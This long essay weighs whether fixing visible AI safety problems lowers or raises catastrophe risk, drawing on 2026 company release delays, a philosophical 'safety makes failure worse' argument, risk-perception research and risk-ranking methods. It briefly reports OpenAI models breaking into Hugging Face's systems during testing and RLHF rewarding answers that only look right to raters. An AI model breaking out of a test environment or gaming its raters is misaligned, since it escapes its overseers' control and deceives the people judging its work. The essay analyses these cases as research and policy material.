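Suppose a visible problem would add four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if a company released its AI without solving it. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the company would do so, and that otherwise it would wait until somebody solved the problem. Fixing the problem now then reduces the risk by two percentage points on average, because the fix doesn't change the risk in cases where the company would have waited.

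In the cases where the company would have waited, the fix brings the release forward. Suppose researchers can remove half a point of risk from hidden problems in each month of waiting. Losing a four-month wait adds two points of risk in half the cases, or one point on average, and the fix lowers the total risk by one point. Losing a twelve-month wait adds three points on average, and the fix raises the total risk by one point.

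| Chance that the company would have waited | Change in risk if the wait is 4 months | Change in risk if the wait is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 points | −4 points |
| 50% | −1 point | +1 point |
| 100% | +2 points | +6 points |

Every case in the table has the same technical problem and the same remedy. Whether the remedy helps depends on what the company would have done without it. An estimate of marginal value that assumes the remedy changes nobody's behaviour would give −4 points in every case.

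We can use the same numbers to check Dai's claim about making hidden problems visible. Suppose a hidden problem would also add four points, and the company is about to release its AI without knowing about it. Solving the problem removes four points if the company adopts the solution. Making it visible gives a 50% chance that the company will wait for a solution, which removes two points on average. If the wait is four months, it also removes an average of one point from other hidden problems, so making the problem visible removes three points in total, three quarters as much as solving it. If the wait is twelve months, the total is five points, more than solving the problem removes. But if the company ignores the problem, making it visible removes no risk.

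The example's steady half a point per month is a simplification. Dai suspects that each extra month of a pause may be worth more than the last, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways and solving only a few of those problems would leave the others in place. Losing a short pause would then do less harm than the example suggests, and losing a long one could do more.

### Would leaders hold back?

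One of Dai's readers doubted the claim that leaders will wait, calling it "the halt assumption". About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader thought competition would lead companies to deploy an AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave. If so, improving the spec would make the AI safer without making it arrive sooner.

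Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems are likely to delay deployment. The reasoning holds with that restriction, but it may apply to few problems. The restriction also weakens the case for making hidden problems visible, since a newly visible problem delays deployment only if leaders will wait for a solution.

Events in 2026 give some idea of how long leaders wait. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some insiders wanted them to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases,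 and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The report doesn't settle the question, because the employees were predicting what their executives would do and the companies were describing what they might do. The companies' earlier decisions are better evidence. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the "critical" threshold but still planned a broad release, with the most powerful cyber capabilities initially limited to trusted testers. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety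 concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It also delayed the general release of some models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes. The release delay closely matches Dai's third step, because better misuse detection would lead to an earlier release.

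Sceptics can also point to Anthropic, which dropped its binding commitment to pause in February 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A later post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's training delay, and that new models kept arriving throughout the autumn. But it accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company mentioned a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

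Leaders do seem to wait because of some visible problems, but only for weeks or months, and a partial fix may satisfy them. If the wait in the example were six weeks, losing it would add only about 0.4 points of risk on average, while the fix would remove two. The fix would do more harm than good only if research on hidden problems removed more than about 2.7 points of risk a month, over five times the assumed rate.

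Delaying also gains less time if a competitor goes ahead. Anthropic refused a military request on safety grounds, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

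A developer can hold back a model's public release and still use it internally. Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called "Model 2", but its staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One of Dai's readers pointed out that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training. If so, hidden problems could cause harm during the delay that was meant to allow time for solving them.

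Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He also called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Anthropic would discover that it couldn't build AI safely, or why it would then stop. Even a sincere promise of this kind covers only the dangers that leaders recognise, which is Dai's point about illegible problems.

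### Partly visible problems and useful groundwork

Dai admitted that legibility is a matter of degree and treated it as two categories for simplicity. Trying to solve a partly legible problem may be a good way to show people that it exists. One reader suggested that failed attempts could help too, because if defences against attacks on AI safeguards keep failing, the results could support a more cautious policy.

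Legibility also varies between people, so a problem may be obvious to safety researchers but obscure to the executives who decide on releases. Another reader saw much of Dai's reasoning in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrusted AI. As this reader interprets him, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies don't yet recognise but probably will by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI. If companies will recognise a problem anyway, preparing a solution may be more useful than working for years to persuade them that it exists. Dai is more pessimistic about this for philosophical problems.

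Visible problems can also be easier to work on. The reader who defended work on model specs argued that the best time for safety research may be just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate a problem in experiments and test their solutions. Dai assumed equal tractability in the comparison, so a large enough advantage in tractability could outweigh the downside of earlier deployment. The reader conceded that a visible problem would also be less neglected.

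Some hidden problems may be impossible to solve without first working on visible ones. Dai attributed a version of this reply to Paul Christiano. Making current models follow people's wishes is a fairly legible problem, and doing the same for systems too capable for people to supervise easily is a less legible one. Work on the first might provide the knowledge and skills needed for the second. Dai questioned how strong this dependency is, and whether still less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. If the dependency is real, an assessment of the early work should count the later risk it helps remove in its favor, and any earlier deployment it causes against it.

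The alignment researcher John Wentworth worried more about fixes that make hidden problems worse than about timing. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It corrects many faults that raters can see, but it can also reward mistakes that look right to them. In the example above, such a fix could add risk even if it didn't change the date the company released its AI.

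Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's argument because it opposes a direct improvement on the grounds that other people will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual case against advancing AI capabilities has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai has a point that other people's responses matter in both cases, but a prediction that they will respond badly still needs evidence. In the table, the likelihood of a bad response ranges from certain to nonexistent.

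### When safety measures postpone a larger failure

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe another way a fix can backfire. A rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet above the ground when she asks a bystander for chalk. The chalk will improve her grip and help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if the bystander gives it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

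The philosophers' argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

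Together these claims imply that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The conclusion doesn't extend to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues' argument requires only that a system keeps growing more powerful until it fails, whereas Dai's depends on leaders releasing a system earlier.

Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. If failure isn't certain, a measure that halves the chance of failure but doubles the damage leaves the expected loss unchanged. If the damage less than doubles, the measure reduces the expected loss and is worthwhile.

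Cappelen and colleagues think it is very hard for safety to keep up with the growing danger from AI, because the potential damage may have no limit and safety would have to become almost perfect. Yet safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and shutdown devices. Preventing all harm also takes increasing precision, far more than causing harm does. Even if AI improved safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be disastrous.

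These are good reasons to doubt that people can prevent every failure forever, but they leave open whether safety measures can greatly reduce the chance of one. There may also be a limit to how much damage a failure can do. The philosophers accept that, if there is, their argument applies only until AI reaches a level at which failure might be fatal. Beyond that level, postponing a failure gains time without making it worse. They doubt there is a limit, since an AI could do worse than kill everyone.

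Other replies concern what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they save it, the first successful attack kills fifteen times as many people, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The philosophers agree that the police should save the village. They reply that nobody can be so certain about AI, and that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. With these numbers, that would have to lower the town's chance of being destroyed by about seven percentage points to make up for the deaths in the village.

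Preventing an early failure may add little, or backfire, if the failure would have made people more careful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that concern about safety rose after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Isolating the test better would have prevented both the break-in and the added concern. But Amodei said that Anthropic's six-week delay wasn't a response to any incident, so it isn't clear how much restraint such incidents produce.

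Cappelen and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that a larger first failure would teach people more. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse for the same reason. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a bad fall could change how people approach the next climb or stop them climbing at all. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope of stopping all future climbs naive, but admit they have no decisive argument against it. They are also unconvinced that AI's benefits would outweigh a final catastrophe, because those benefits are so uncertain.

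People could instead try to limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread. They worry about measures that make the timing of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year five then does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year two or year eight, the average date is the same, but the average damage is 34 units.

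Some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. The philosophers accept that providing handles could be a great idea even though she would fall from higher up, because the expected injury could still be smaller.

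## How a sense of control changes judgments of risk

An available remedy should lower the estimated probability of a harm only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it, but people don't always judge risks this way. Psychologists have found that people tend to be more optimistic about dangers they feel able to control, and that some people doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. Most of this research is about health, climate change and crime, and very little is about AI.

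### Control and optimism about one's own risk

People consistently think that bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others, a tendency called the optimistic bias. In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) combined results from 27 independent samples and found that people who felt more control over future events showed more of this bias. The strength of the link depended on participants' nationality, student status and level of risk, and on how researchers measured the bias.

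*Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* surveyed more than 8,600 people during the Covid pandemic. Participants thought they had a fair amount of control over whether they caught the virus, but little or none over how ill it would make them. They were optimistic about how they would fare relative to other people on both, with average answers 0.80 standard deviations on the optimistic side of neutral for infection and 0.35 for severity. Perceived control explained only part of this gap. The size of the gap varied from person to person, and how much more control people felt over infection than over severity accounted for about 1% of that variation.

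Someone who feels safe because a danger is controllable may be making the first of the four faulty inferences, that a fixable problem must be a small risk. But the feeling can also be accurate. A person who avoids crowds is less likely to catch a virus, and it is possible for most people to be safer than average. If nine drivers each have a 1% chance of an accident and the tenth driver has a 91% chance, the average is 10%, and nine of the ten are right to think their risk is below it. The mistake is to feel safer because of control that one doesn't use, like a smoker who feels safe because he could stop at any time. The link between control and optimism doesn't show how often people make this mistake, because careful people may feel more in control and also be safer.

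This research also compares how people judge their own risk with how they judge other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001) reviewed studies of what strengthens or weakens the optimistic bias. According to Helweg-Larsen's summary in *Overview of Moderators*, perceived control appeared to affect the bias mainly by changing people's estimates of their own risk rather than the average person's. A forecast of an AI catastrophe that would reach everyone involves no such comparison, so the finding may not apply to it.

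A sense of control is more relevant when a company judges its own product. Suppose five AI companies each have an independent 3% chance of causing a serious accident. Each company knows that its own staff can correct its model, so it estimates its own chance at 1%, but correctly estimates the others' at 3%. The chance of at least one accident is about 14%, but a regulator who relied on the companies' estimates of their own risk would put it at about 5%. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies make this error.

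### Solution aversion

Disliking a remedy can also affect what people believe about the problem. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that many American conservatives doubt climate science partly because the best-known remedies involve government regulation. They tested the idea in four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime. The experiments each had 120 to 188 participants.

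In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise this century, together with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted. When the policy relied on the free market, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

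The gap is large, but the estimate is imprecise. The researchers divided participants by party and by policy, so each percentage probably came from a few dozen people. If 30 Republicans read each version, the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points.

The crime study found a similar reaction on the other side of American politics. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Campbell told Duke Today that a proposed solution logically shouldn't influence belief in the problem (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014).

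This resembles the third faulty inference, from "nothing can be done" to "it is unlikely", except that here something can be done and people object to it. Future warming does depend on which policies governments adopt, but the Republicans' answers moved in the opposite direction from what an all-things-considered forecast would support. Someone who expects voters to reject a carbon tax should expect more warming, and someone who expects the market to deliver clean technology should expect less.

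A better defence is that a proposed remedy may be evidence of the speaker's motives. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is real, and that any speaker would report a real problem. If the problem isn't real, a speaker who wants new regulation for other reasons has a 60% chance of reporting it anyway, and a speaker who dislikes regulation has a 20% chance. A warning from the first speaker should raise the listener's probability to about 63%, and the same warning from the second should raise it to about 83%. Participants in the climate experiment may have had such suspicions, although both groups read the same scientific statement.

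AI warnings often come with a proposal for regulation or a pause, and speakers who want action have a motive to present a conditional warning as a flat prediction. Listeners can reasonably allow for that, but even a speaker with a strong motive to exaggerate may be describing a real danger, so listeners should then look for evidence from people who have nothing to gain from the policy.

Another set of climate experiments comes even closer to the third inference. Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that frightening messages about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by denying the problem. Among people who strongly believed in a just world, a dire message reduced scepticism about climate change if it presented the problem as solvable and increased it if it didn't. The messages had no such effect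 on people who held this belief weakly.

Making a danger look hopeless may lead some people to doubt that it exists. But when Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) set out to replicate the earlier result in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, they noted that psychologists disagree about whether the effect of a dire message depends in this way on whether the problem seems solvable. Two experiments on a disputed effect are a weak basis for predicting how people will respond to warnings about AI.

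### Threat and efficacy in fear appeals

Health campaigns often use "fear appeals", messages meant to frighten people into taking precautions. Several theories of how these work separate people's beliefs about the threat from their beliefs about what they can do. In protection motivation theory, people make a threat appraisal and a coping appraisal, each with three parts. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies the theory to whether students check what AI has written for them. The theory's six parts correspond fairly well to the quantities involved in deciding whether to work on an AI failure mode.

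| Part of the theory | What a student might ask | Nearest equivalent for a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: severity | How bad would it be to hand in a false claim? | Loss if the harm happens |
| Threat: vulnerability | How likely is this text to contain one? | Probability of the harm |
| Threat: rewards of not acting | How much time do I save by not checking? | Gain from leaving the problem alone |
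| Coping: response efficacy | Would checking find the mistake? | Fall in probability if people apply the remedy |
| Coping: self-efficacy | Am I able to check? | Chance that one's own attempt succeeds |
| Coping: response cost | How much work is it? | Cost of the effort |

A student can be sure that a text contains mistakes and still leave it unchecked because the library is closed or the deadline is in ten minutes. That may be sensible, but it doesn't make the text more accurate.

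*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received such a message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

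Some fear appeals include an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can carry out the recommended action or that it will work. One hypothesis was that fear appeals backfire without this statement, and a weaker one was that they only work less well. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for the weaker hypothesis and none for the other. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, although earlier meta-analyses had variously found positive effects, negative effects and no effect.

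It is reasonable to be more willing to act after learning that the action works. People would be mistaken only if the efficacy statement also changed their estimates of the danger they faced before acting, as in the first and fourth faulty inferences. The meta-analysis can't show whether it did, because its outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour concerning the risk or the recommended solution. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were.

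Tannenbaum and colleagues separated how severe a message made the harm seem from how likely it made the harm seem for the reader personally. For example, one campaign told women that one in fourteen would develop breast cancer, and the version stressing likelihood added that the reader ran that risk too. Messages that stressed personal likelihood but not severity changed intentions and behaviour but not attitudes, while messages that stressed both changed all three. The two parts of threat can therefore have different effects, and a measure of general "concern" would not distinguish them.

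Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting habit. Much of what might reduce AI risk is neither, since a reader can't personally make a company's model safe and may correctly believe that one letter to a legislator will achieve very little. Results about vaccination and smoking may therefore not predict well how people respond to risks that only governments or companies can reduce.

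### Messages about AI risk

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's project at Oxford, is the closest test on AI. Johanna, who ran the study, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

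The fear article raised ratings of existential risk the most and the hope article the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It looks as though reading about remedies made the risk seem smaller. That would be reasonable if readers were estimating the overall chance of a catastrophe, because efforts already under way make a fix more likely, but not if they were estimating the danger without those efforts. Other differences between the articles could also explain the ratings, since there was only one article of each kind. For example, readers found the fear article less credible.

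All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hope article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Johanna attributed the hope article's result partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. Readers of the hope article saw less risk than readers of the fear article but were about as willing to regulate, which is consistent with people judging the size of a risk separately from the value of acting on it. However, the fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Johanna tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and advised interpreting the results with caution.

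A different kind of good news may reduce support for action. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI adoption. These messages changed how harmful AI seemed, whereas the hope article mostly changed how preventable the harm seemed. Lower support for regulation makes sense if AI does less damage, because there is less for regulation to prevent.

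*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People may feel that they can do more about their children's use of chatbots than about human extinction, but threats to children are also closer and easier to picture, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot with 100 participants, short explanations of AI risk increased both concern and support for regulation, but the pilot also leaves open whether one caused the other.

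Reading about a danger can also change what people think of a remedy. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on readers. As a check, the researchers also had 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks, and these readers became less confident that safety testing works. The data were about 37 times as likely if reading the excerpts changed their confidence as if it didn't. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed readers' views about people losing control of AI.

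So a frightening text may make a problem look less tractable without clearly making it look more likely. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions may have caused part of the change. Readers also viewed AI's effect on society less positively afterward, which is firmer evidence that the text changed their minds.

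One recent survey did measure probability and priority separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The 70% estimate was conditional on unimpeded AI development, so it is closer to a business-as-usual estimate than to a forecast of what will happen. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so the survey can't show whether high probability estimates led people to call for action.

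No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how solvable an AI danger looked while keeping its description the same, so the effect of tractability on beliefs about AI risk is untested, including among experts. Experts know more about the available remedies, which could protect them from these errors, but they also have more control over AI systems and more at stake in particular remedies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the dangers may make experts worry, or worried experts may read more about them, and neither explanation requires a sense of control.

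A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could describe the same failure mode to all participants and tell half of them about a cheap remedy that nobody has yet funded. They could then ask everyone how likely the harm is if nobody does any more work, how likely it is all things considered, and whether somebody should fund more work. Learning about the remedy shouldn't change the first answer, but it could reasonably lower the second and increase support for funding. Researchers could also test for solution aversion by varying who has to apply the remedy or whether participants would welcome it.

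## Rules that rank risks by size

Organisations often adopt a written rule for ranking dangers, partly to avoid judging them by how much control they feel they have or how much they dislike a remedy. Most of these rules rank dangers by probability and severity. The resulting list may identify the largest risks reasonably well, but people then use it to decide where to spend money, which also requires knowing what each remedy would achieve.

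### How a risk matrix produces a rank

A risk matrix is a table with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and a team rates a danger by finding its row and column. The method spread through military, engineering and corporate standards. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) noted that little research had checked whether risk matrices improved decisions.

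The ratings are coarse. Suppose a matrix has three equal bands of probability and three equal bands of loss up to $100 million. A 34% chance of losing $34 million and a 66% chance of losing $66 million both fall in the middle cell, although the expected losses are $11.6 million and $43.6 million.

Many users believe that a risk matrix's ratings at least reflect the order of the risks by size, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) points out. Cox worked out that for this to be even roughly true, every risk with a high rating must at least be larger than every risk with a low one. The column for the lowest probabilities reaches down to zero, so each of its cells contains some risks smaller than some in the low-rated corner. No cell in that column can therefore have a high rating.

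A matrix that has five equal bands of probability and passes Cox's test can never give the top rating to a danger with a 5% chance of happening, however much damage it would do. This is a problem for AI, where many of the dangers people worry about most are improbable and extremely severe. A designer can make the lowest band very narrow, so that the limit applies only to rarer events, or give improbable but severe dangers a high rating anyway and fail Cox's test.

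A risk matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, so worse events are rarer. A matrix with two rows and two columns, split at 0.5, gives a medium rating when either number is above 0.5 and a low rating when both are below. A risk with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, though probability times severity is only 0.065. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated low, though its product is 0.14. Every medium risk here has a smaller product than every low one, so tossing a coin would give a better ranking. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

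### Three risks and a limited budget

Better numbers would fix those faults, but Cox's other complaint, that the ratings aren't enough to decide how to divide a budget among remedies, would still apply. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI company knows the exact expected loss from three failure modes and has one possible remedy for each.

| Failure mode | Expected loss | Rating | Cost of remedy | Loss prevented |
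|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | $100 million | High | $6 million | $15 million |
| Wrong medical advice | $40 million | Medium | $5 million | $30 million |
| Outages | $20 million | Low | $3 million | $20 million |

If the company has $8 million and starts with the highest-rated risk, it spends $6 million on data theft, can't afford either of the other remedies with the remaining $2 million, and prevents $15 million of loss. The other two remedies together cost $8 million and prevent $50 million. The data theft remedy is worth buying only when the company has $14 million, enough for all three.

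No fixed order of the three works for every budget. With $4 million, the company should fix outages and leave the medical advice alone. With $6 million, it should do the reverse. Ranking the remedies by loss prevented per dollar works much better than ranking the risks, but it still fails at $6 million because it puts outages first and leaves $3 million that can't pay for another remedy. The company has to compare whole combinations of remedies. It also has to look for remedies that would reduce several risks at once, such as better monitoring, and a table that rates each risk separately gives it no reason to do so.

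### "Worst things first"

The United States had a long public argument about ranking environmental risks by size. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They judged each problem's risk of cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and damage to property and other things people value. The agency's spending followed public concern more closely than it followed these judgments. The EPA spent a great deal on hazardous waste sites, which posed a fairly modest risk, and little on the large risk from indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer.

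The EPA's staff had deliberately left out how easily each problem could be controlled and what that would cost. They also judged the risk that remained under existing controls, which is the height of the risk curve at baseline effort. A problem could therefore rank low just because an expensive programme was already controlling it, and moving money out of that programme would let the risk rise again.

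The agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the work and published *Reducing Risk* in 1990. Its first recommendation was that the EPA should target the best opportunities for reducing risk. That depends on how much risk a given amount of effort would remove, but most of the ranking the board had to work with was based on how large each risk was, and the whole approach became known by the slogan "worst things first".

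Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding collected the arguments in *Worst Things First?* (1994), a book based on a 1992 conference. Several contributors objected to ranking problems at all. Mary O'Brien thought that an agency that ranks problems is deciding which ones to neglect, when it could compare ways to solve them. Barry Commoner, a biologist, argued for preventing pollution by changing how industry makes things, as the United States had done when it took lead out of petrol. Nicholas Ashford wanted to start where new technology offered the largest improvement. Robert Bullard, a sociologist, objected that national totals hide risks concentrated in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

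O'Brien, Commoner and Ashford were all, in different ways, asking the agency to begin with remedies. Defenders of ranking had a good partial answer. An agency that can't do everything at once already has an order of priorities, and headlines and lobbying will set it unless the agency makes an explicit comparison. But this argument supports ranking remedies at least as well as it supports ranking risks.

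John Graham and James Hammitt argued in *Refining the CRA Framework* (1996), a chapter on comparative risk assessment, that an agency should compare options for reducing risk, including their costs, because those are what it chooses between. Comparing every option would take a lot of work. The EPA had 31 problems to rank, and each might have dozens of remedies, all needing an estimate of cost and effect. An agency can avoid much of this work by using size to pick a shortlist of problems and comparing remedies only for those, but it would then miss an excellent remedy for a small problem.

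Radon shows why it also matters which agency does the ranking. The risk is large, and the usual remedy, a pipe and fan that draw the gas out from under the house, is fairly cheap. But the houses belong to private owners, and the EPA has little legal power over indoor air. It can mostly spend its budget only on information and persuasion, so the risk reduction it gets per dollar depends on how many owners then install a fan.

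### How many more lives the same money could save

Ranking remedies by cost-effectiveness should save more lives than ranking them by the size of the risk or public concern. In the 1990s, researchers at Harvard tried to estimate how many more. Tammy Tengs and colleagues, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was about $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

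*The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996) covers the 185 measures for which Tengs and Graham could find national costs and effects. They estimated that the country was spending about $21.4 billion a year on these measures and preventing about 56,700 early deaths. They calculated that spending the same money first on the measures that saved the most lives per dollar, and extending each one to everybody it could help before moving to the next, would have prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the total.

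People who wanted less regulation cited the figure widely, often as the number of Americans killed each year by wasteful environmental rules. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman attacked this use of it in *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement* (2002). Most of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to redirect. The calculation also counted only deaths, so it left out benefits such as protecting a river or preventing brain damage in children.

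Heinzerling also objected to discounting, the practice of giving later benefits less weight. At the 5% annual rate the Harvard researchers used, preventing a death 20 years from now counts about 38% as much as preventing one today. Since cancers often appear decades after exposure, discounting makes controlling toxic substances look much less effective than a vaccine.

Moving the money would also be difficult because companies pay for most pollution control, while insurers, patients and governments pay for medical care. If the government dropped a rule on factory emissions, the factory's owners would keep the savings, and nobody would get an extra vaccination. A single planner with accurate estimates and control of all the spending could have achieved the 60,000, but no such planner existed.

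These criticisms are good reasons not to use the figure as a death toll from regulation. They are much weaker evidence against the finding that the cost of saving a life differs enormously between measures. The choice of discount rate might explain a factor of two or three between vaccines and toxin control, but the median costs differ by a factor of almost 150. With differences that large, a planner could still do much better than "worst things first" even if many of the underlying estimates are wrong.

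### The burden of disease

A similar dispute arose in health. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez led the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the harm from each disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to an equivalent amount of illness. The study ranked the world's diseases in a single list by the harm they cause, and governments and donors began to use it when discussing priorities.

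Alan Williams, a health economist at York, objected to setting priorities by total disease burden in *Calculating the Global Burden of Disease* (1999). To choose between treatments, a health service needs to know how much each would improve people's health for a given cost. It doesn't need the total burden for that, and looking at the total may draw money towards high-burden diseases that nobody can do much about.

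Suppose one disease causes 100 million DALYs a year, and the best available treatment costs $1,000 per DALY prevented. Another disease causes 2 million DALYs a year, and its treatment costs $20 per DALY prevented. A donor with $10 million could prevent 10,000 DALYs from the first disease or 500,000 from the second. The money would do 50 times more good if spent on the second disease, even though the first is 50 times larger.

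Murray and Lopez replied in 2000 that they had never proposed dividing money by burden alone. They saw burden as one input to decisions, alongside the cost-effectiveness of treatments. They thought it also had other uses, such as tracking whether a population's health was improving and setting research priorities. Measuring both burden and cost-effectiveness in DALYs also lets people compare what a treatment achieves with how much of the disease is left.

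Williams was right about the choice between existing treatments, and Murray and Lopez didn't really dispute it. They disagreed more about how people would use a league table of diseases. Williams expected officials to read it as a list of priorities, whatever its makers advised. That would be the second faulty inference, that a large risk should come first.

### What the size of a risk is good for

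The simplest way to use a risk's size is as an upper limit on what a remedy can achieve. In the example, spending $40 million on the cheap treatment would prevent all of the disease, assuming the cost per DALY stayed the same, and further money would have to go elsewhere. If an AI failure mode has an expected loss of $5 million, a $10 million remedy for that failure mode alone can't be worth buying, so nobody needs to study how well it works.

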